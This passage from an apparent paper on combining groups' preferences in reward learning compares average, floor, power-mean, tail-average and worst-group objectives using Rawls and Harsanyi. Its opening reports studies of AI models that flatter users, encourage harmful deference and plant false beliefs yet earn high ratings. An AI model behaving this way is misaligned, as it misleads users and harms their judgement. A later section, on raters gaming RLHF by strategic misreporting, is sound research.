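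Sharma and colleagues found signs of this in more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, values or actions got a thumbs up more often than the rest. So did those in which a user seemed to have adopted a false belief, presumably because the user didn't know it was false. Approval was well below normal when users had acted against their values, perhaps because many regretted it. Ratings can therefore record a harm only if someone notices it in time.

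A reward model need not reproduce users' mistakes in full. The same researchers tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite harmful deference and generated 32 answers to each. The answers the reward model scored highest were about as likely as the others to encourage deference. This is better than the thumbs-up data might suggest, but training on those scores would do little to reduce the problem.

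### Ratings that cover longer periods

A defender of the worst-group objective can reply that the problem is asking people for ratings too early. Someone who rates a model after using it for a month knows more about it than someone who compares two answers, and most developers could collect these later ratings from willing users.

The trial by Kirk and colleagues gives this reply some support. People rated the warm and cold versions of the model about equally helpful throughout, but after the first conversation they rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was only 4 points. First ratings therefore overstate how much people will enjoy a warm model over time. But people still found the warm versions more engaging after a month, so training on the later ratings would have weakened the preference for warmth without reversing it.

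Longer exposure could even make ratings less reliable. In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people felt increasingly understood by the flattering AI, although it kept no memory of earlier conversations. A developer who asked people how understood they felt would have found more support for flattery in the third week than in the first.

Asking people about their lives may work better than asking what they think of the model. Two weeks after the trial by Zhao and colleagues ended, participants who had gone without AI for longer reported feeling more competent and more in control of their lives, by about 0.18 standard deviations on each measure. Ratings of individual answers could not have recorded these differences, which had not appeared when the trial ended.

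None of these researchers used the later measurements to train a model. Sharma and colleagues recommend training on long-term outcomes as future work, but this would be difficult. A developer knows which answer to make more likely when a rater prefers one of two, but if a user is lonelier after a year, the cause might be any of several thousand answers or something unrelated to them, such as a divorce.

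The randomised comparison of whole models described earlier would be easier. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, a developer would need about 1,570 people per model. If they all had to come from a group that makes up 0.15 per cent of users, such as those who show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, the developer would need a random sample of about a million users per model. A company with a billion users could manage this, with careful safeguards for people at risk, but it would also have to keep participants in the study. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, 14 per cent of the two-week group and 26 per cent of the one-day group didn't complete the final survey, and people in the most serious trouble may be the least likely to reply.

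## Choosing an aggregation rule after the test

Suppose a developer has compared whole models in this way and knows roughly how much each group of users gains from each model in a year. The developer still has to decide how to combine the groups' gains, because the best model for one group may be poor for another.

### From the conditions to a rule

The developer should first state which level the choice concerns. For a training objective, this is usually one user's history, because the imagined chooser will live with a year of answers. The developer should then list everyone the answers affect, including people who never rate anything, such as the tenant who receives the landlord's letter. Fixed rules deal with outputs that nobody should receive. If different people can have different answers, some conflicts disappear without an aggregation rule.

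For the conflicts that remain, the developer checks Rawls's three conditions by asking how uncertain the group sizes and rates of harm are, how much people still gain above the level that the most cautious policy guarantees, and whether any policy leaves someone with a result they could hardly accept.

| What the developer finds | Rule that fits |
|---|---|
| Usable probabilities, gains that matter at every level, no result that is hard to accept | Average objective |
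| Results below a known level are hard to accept, but gains above it still matter | Average with a floor at that level |
| Results become steadily more serious as they fall, with no clear threshold | Power mean or tail average |
| Very insecure probabilities, little interest in gains above the minimum, and a result that is hard to accept under every other policy | Worst-group objective |

### Three policies for two groups

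Suppose 90 per cent of users belong to a majority and 10 per cent to a minority. The developer has measured the yearly benefit of each of three policies to a typical member of each group.

| Policy | Majority | Minority | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 2 | 9.2 |
| Second | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Third | 9 | 5 | 8.6 |

The average objective selects the first policy and the worst-group objective selects the second. Suppose users' reports suggest that a year of answers is adequate if it is worth at least 4. Maximizing the average with a floor of 4 rules out the first policy and selects the third. This lowers the average by 0.6, while maximin lowers it by 3.2. Moving from the third policy to the second gives each member of the minority one more unit and takes three from each member of the majority.

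Rawls's conditions could still make the second policy right, but each would have to hold to an extreme degree if it were the only one that held:

- **Probabilities.** The chance of belonging to the minority would have to be above 75 per cent. Below 25 per cent the first policy has the highest average, and between the two figures the third does.
- **Gains above the minimum.** Each unit above 6 would have to be worth less than a twenty-seventh of a unit below it.
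- **Unacceptable outcomes.** The minority's result under the third policy would have to be worth less than −21 instead of 5, and its result under the first less than −30 instead of 2.

The conditions require much less together than separately. Suppose the minority makes up 30 per cent of users and each unit above 6 is worth a quarter of a unit. The second policy then ranks first if the minority's result under the third is worth less than 4.25. This example supports Rawls's claim that the three conditions work best in combination.

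### The average, with and without a floor

Let B(g) be the average benefit to group *g* and w(g) its share of users. The average objective maximises

Σ w(g) B(g).

Maximising the average counts a unit of benefit equally whoever receives it, and Harsanyi's theorem supports adding benefits this way. But it can neglect a group even when helping that group would take little from others. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) prove that maximising an average can leave one group below its minimum even when some option would have met every group's minimum. The first policy does this to the minority.

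A developer can detect the problem by reporting the lowest group's score alongside the average, as *APPA* (2026) does, but a few terrible answers may not show up in either figure.

A floor changes the problem to

maximise Σ w(g) B(g), subject to B(g) ≥ b(g) for every group,

where b(g) is the least that group *g* may receive. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove, for a model in which benefits are linear, that this is the same as maximising a weighted sum with extra weight on anyone who would otherwise fall below their floor.

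If the developer can mix the three policies, giving the third policy's answers two-thirds of the time and the first policy's otherwise gives the minority exactly 4 and an average of 8.8. The same mixture is optimal without a floor if each member of the minority counts three times as much as each member of the majority. Raising the floor from 4 to 5 lowers the average by 0.2. Raising it from 5 to 6 lowers the average by 2.6, which amounts to counting each member of the minority 27 times. The worst-group objective is equivalent to setting the floor as high as possible, so a developer who uses it always makes the last increase, however much that lowers the average.

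Wojtowicz and colleagues also tested floors on the preferences of 2,387 raters from the Community Alignment dataset. Under the policy with the best average, some people did worse than if the model had chosen between answers at random. Floors prevented this but lowered the average, and higher floors lowered it more. Most of the loss came from a few people whose floors were hard to meet.

Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, apply a floor directly to reward learning. They maximise the main population's average reward, minus the usual KL penalty, while keeping a protected group's average reward above a minimum. They note that a developer who has no zero point for that minimum can instead require a certain improvement over the reference model.

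Their guarantee covers the average over a fixed set of prompts, but not each prompt or a later change in what people ask. If a floor fails for these reasons, the group's average may equal the floor while many of its members are below it, or the group may fall below it as soon as the mix of prompts changes.

Rawls complained that any such floor is ad hoc. This matters less if many floors lead to the same choice. Here, if the developer must pick one policy, any floor above 2 and up to 5 selects the third. The developer should still set the floor before seeing which policy it selects.

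### Rules that give the worse-off more weight

A floor treats 3.9 and 4.1 very differently. If benefits have no such threshold, the developer can use a power mean,

(Σ w(g) B(g)^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ no greater than 1.

At ρ = 1, the formula gives the average benefit. As ρ falls, low benefits count for more, and when ρ is very negative the result is close to the lowest benefit. At ρ = 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, which *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) describes as reducing the influence of people with unusually high benefits.

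A tail average instead looks only at the worst-served fraction α of people and averages their benefits. It equals

q − (average shortfall below q) / α,

where *q* is the benefit at the edge of that fraction and anyone above *q* has a shortfall of zero. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) gives an example in which 4 per cent of results are 0, 8 per cent are 0.5 and the rest are 1. The worst tenth consists of all the zeros and enough of the 0.5s to fill it, so its average is 0.3.

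The next table applies both kinds of rule to the three policies, with the highest value in bold.

| Rule | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power mean, ρ = 0 | **8.51** | 6 | 8.49 |
| Power mean, ρ = −1 | 7.14 | 6 | **8.33** |
| Power mean, ρ = −15 | 2.33 | **6** | 5.83 |
| Average of the worst 50% | **8.4** | 6 | 8.2 |
| Average of the worst 20% | 6 | 6 | **7** |
| Average of the worst 10% | 2 | **6** | 5 |

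Power means select the second policy only when ρ is below about −12.6, and tail averages only when α is below about 13 per cent. Moderate priority for the worse-off therefore leads to the third policy, as a floor does.

Power means depend heavily on where zero lies. If the developer adds 10 to every benefit, the power mean with ρ = −1 ranks the first policy highest instead of the third. The developer can test for this sensitivity by varying ρ and the zero point slightly. If the choice keeps changing, the developer's assumptions determine it rather than the ratings.

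Tail averages protect individuals without needing group labels, so they can cover the slow reader in a group that is doing well on average. But *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning* (2026) explains that only the worst fraction of a sample is informative. A survey of 2,000 users therefore supplies just 100 useful records for the worst 5 per cent.

Some of those records will be in the worst tenth by bad luck. If every user had exactly the same benefit and the measurement error had a standard deviation of 1, the worst tenth would still appear to be about 1.75 units below average. The developer should measure the same people again. If most of them score near the average the second time, the rule has been responding to measurement error.

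The worst-group objective maximises the lowest B(g). It has an advantage when the first condition holds, because it doesn't require an estimate of each group's size. It typically fails by imposing large losses on everyone else for a small gain to one group, which produces a large ratio of loss to gain per person. When data are scarce, the developer may misjudge what the group wants, so that even the small gain isn't real. In that case, new ratings from members of that group, kept out of training, would show no improvement.

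Collecting more labels from poorly represented people could help. Ding and colleagues used a power mean to decide whom to ask for labels, rather than to train the policy. People labelled 20 per cent of the comparisons and an AI predicted the rest. When the method prioritised a chosen group and people whose preferences the AI predicted badly, the trained policies recovered 75 to 86 per cent of the accuracy lost by using AI labels alone.

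### Separate answers for different users

If the developer can tell the two groups apart, it can give each group its favourite policy by maximising B(g) separately for each. The majority then gets 10 and the minority 6, for an average of 9.6, which is better than any shared policy. In the simplest case, given by Brodkey and colleagues, two equally common types of user prefer different answers, and each values its preferred answer at 1 and the other at 0. Any fixed mixture of the answers has an average of 0.5, while giving each type its preferred answer has an average of 1.

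Assigning people to the wrong group reduces this advantage. Suppose the developer misclassifies 19 per cent of each group, about the rate in the earlier example of raters with 19 comparisons each. The groups then average 9.24 and 5.24, which is still better for both than the third policy. But the misclassified members of the minority get only 2, so people need an easy way to correct the setting. If one group changes its settings or rephrases its questions far more often than another, the developer has probably been guessing wrongly.

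Small groups are again the hardest to serve. Brodkey and colleagues prove a guarantee in which the leading error term is ten times as large for a group with 1 per cent of users as for the whole population. With ten possible answers, the guarantee requires one-fifth as many comparisons if raters compare answers that the current policy is likely to give.

Separate settings can't resolve every conflict. A landlord and a tenant may want different letters, but the landlord sends only one. Someone who likes flattery may also choose a setting that harms them, and the harm would show up in later surveys of their life rather than in their ratings.

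### When raters try to influence the result

So far the ratings have been honest. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that raters start to rate strategically once they understand the aggregation rule. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows how one rater can exploit an average. The first rater cares only about one quality of an answer, and the second only about another. Answer A has half a unit of each quality, while answer B has three-quarters of a unit of the first and none of the second.

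With honest ratings, A wins by 1 to 0.75. If the first rater pretends to dislike the second quality as much as the second rater likes it, their opinions cancel and B wins by 0.75 to 0.5. The first rater gains a quarter of a unit and the second rater gets nothing. In the worst case, one dishonest rater can make the policy almost worthless for everyone else.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that MaxMin-RLHF is open to manipulation too. Under a worst-group objective, even a majority can gain by understating how well a policy serves it. In the three-policy example, the majority could claim that the second policy is worth only 1 to them. The lowest reported benefits would then be 2, 1 and 5, so the objective would select the third policy and each member of the majority would get 9 instead of 6.

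Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with *k* raters, any method that never rewards dishonesty can achieve as little as 1/*k* of the best possible average. Their remedy uses medians, because exaggeration hardly moves them. If three raters report 2, 5 and 6, the median is 5, and it stays 5 if the last rater reports 100 instead. Under some assumptions about the possible policies, the most a rater can gain by lying shrinks as each rater supplies more data. But sincere strong feelings hardly move a median either, and a group with 10 per cent of raters will rarely affect it, so it protects minorities poorly.

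Another method that gives people no reason to misreport their preferences is to pick a person at random and answer as that person would like. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that this lost only a limited part of the best average in four datasets, although in theory the loss has no limit. With the three policies, random selection would give the majority 9.6 and the minority 2.4, and the minority's figure is well below the floor. The 2025 paper *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* limits what manipulation can achieve without preventing it entirely. It proves that a group with a share *w* of the population cannot raise the probability of its favourite answer above (1 + *w*)/2. For a group of 10 per cent the limit is 55 per cent, which still leaves a lot of room for manipulation.

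Manipulation would probably show up as a gap between people's ratings and their behaviour. If a group's ratings fall after the developer announces a worst-group rule, but its members finish as many tasks and stay as long as before, the developer has reason to suspect the ratings. Strange ratings don't prove dishonesty, though, because many ratings may not express a settled preference, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgement of harm on 18.6 per cent of prompts. A developer who mistakenly removes raters for manipulation could change the result just as much.

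### Harsanyi's claim of near-agreement

Harsanyi accepted that maximin sometimes leads to reasonable decisions. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* he claimed that it does so only when its choices have the highest expected utility available, or close to it. When maximin and expected-utility maximization differ greatly, he thought maximin is always unreasonable.

The three policies fit this claim well. With the benefits as measured, maximin gives up about a third of the average and looks wrong. If the benefits change enough to reflect Rawls's second and third conditions, the second policy becomes the right choice, but it then also has the highest average. An accurate scale of utility already reflects both conditions, so for one person facing a gamble, Rawls and Harsanyi were often describing the same cases in different terms.

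The condition about probabilities is harder to account for in this way. If nobody knows how large the minority is, Harsanyi's chooser assigns even chances, which makes the third policy worth 7 and the second 6. Someone who refuses to assign chances and takes the guaranteed 6 gives up one unit by Harsanyi's count. Harsanyi never said how close "almost as high" has to be, so his claim is difficult to test here. The claim is much easier to accept in extreme cases. If the third policy gave the majority 100 instead of 9, maximin would still select the second, and hardly anyone would call that reasonable.

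Rawls's conditions remain useful even if Harsanyi was right, because a person can often check them roughly before anyone has measured utilities. Harsanyi's test requires knowing the expected utilities, and someone who knows them no longer needs maximin.

Harsanyi conceded that maximin could serve as a practical approximation, as in his example of income tax, because incomes are all in the same currency and an economist can easily see who is poorest without comparing utilities. Ratings have no common unit, so a worst-group objective requires that comparison.

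The approximation may still be good in particular cases. In the MaxMin-RLHF experiments the majority lost almost nothing, which is the situation Harsanyi had in mind. He quoted Arrow's view that the two principles would have very similar consequences in the real world, but thought they differed greatly in some important cases. A developer can check whether the approximation is good by also training a policy for the average and comparing each group's benefits under the two policies. If the majority loses a lot for a small gain to the minority, the approximation has failed.

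### Fairness, reciprocity and legitimacy

Someone can accept all this and still defend the worst-group objective as a fair way to treat people rather than as a prudent gamble. If that defense is right, the objective doesn't need to meet the three conditions.

Otsuka's example, taken from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, makes this reply persuasive. A family has a healthy child and a disabled child. Moving to the city would give them lives worth 20 and 10, while moving to the suburbs would give them 25 and 6. The suburbs have the higher total, but Otsuka thinks the disabled child's claim should prevail, because a gain matters more to someone who is worse off. He then imagines one child with an even chance of being healthy or disabled. Now the suburbs are better, because their expected value is higher (15.5 against 15) and nobody loses for another person's benefit. Choosing behind a veil of ignorance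 treats the first case as if it were the second, and so ignores the conflict between the two children.

Rawls's later defence of the difference principle relied on reciprocity. He held that, starting from an equal division, the better-off should not gain at the expense of the worse-off. He also argued that giving weight to the gains of the better-off favours people who have already been lucky. Similarly, in reward learning, people with common tastes are lucky that most ratings resemble their own.

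Otsuka objects that reciprocity in this sense doesn't single out the difference principle, because maximizing the average subject to a floor can also leave everyone better off than an equal division. He cites Robert Nozick's complaint that if the worse-off may demand as much as possible in return for cooperating, the better-off could make the same demand.

Otsuka thinks a different argument succeeds, which is that a policy is hard to justify to the worse-off if it benefits, at their expense, people who would be ahead of them anyway. This has less force against the third policy, because the two groups are equal under the second. But comparing claims one person at a time still helps the minority, because it ignores how many people are in each group. The minority's one unit would then have to matter more than three times as much as each of the majority's three units, instead of more than 27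 times as much. Someone could plausibly argue for that if the minority's unit meant understanding medical advice and the majority's three meant nicer prose.

The same argument requires the defender to track particular people. Otsuka describes a change in which Ann's income falls from $75,000 to $50,000 while Ben's rises from $40,000 to $100,000. The lowest income rises by $10,000, but Ann, who is now the worst off, has lost $25,000. The lowest group score can rise in the same way when a different group becomes the worst off. A developer who claims to be helping a badly served group should check that this group gained.

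A developer could also appeal to legitimacy, since a fair process in which the people affected chose a worst-group objective would be a good reason to use it. They might equally choose a floor or an average, so this defence depends on what they decide. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that setting weights and floors gives power to whoever sets them. A developer who appeals to legitimacy would need to show that users had a real say and knew how much each group stood to lose.
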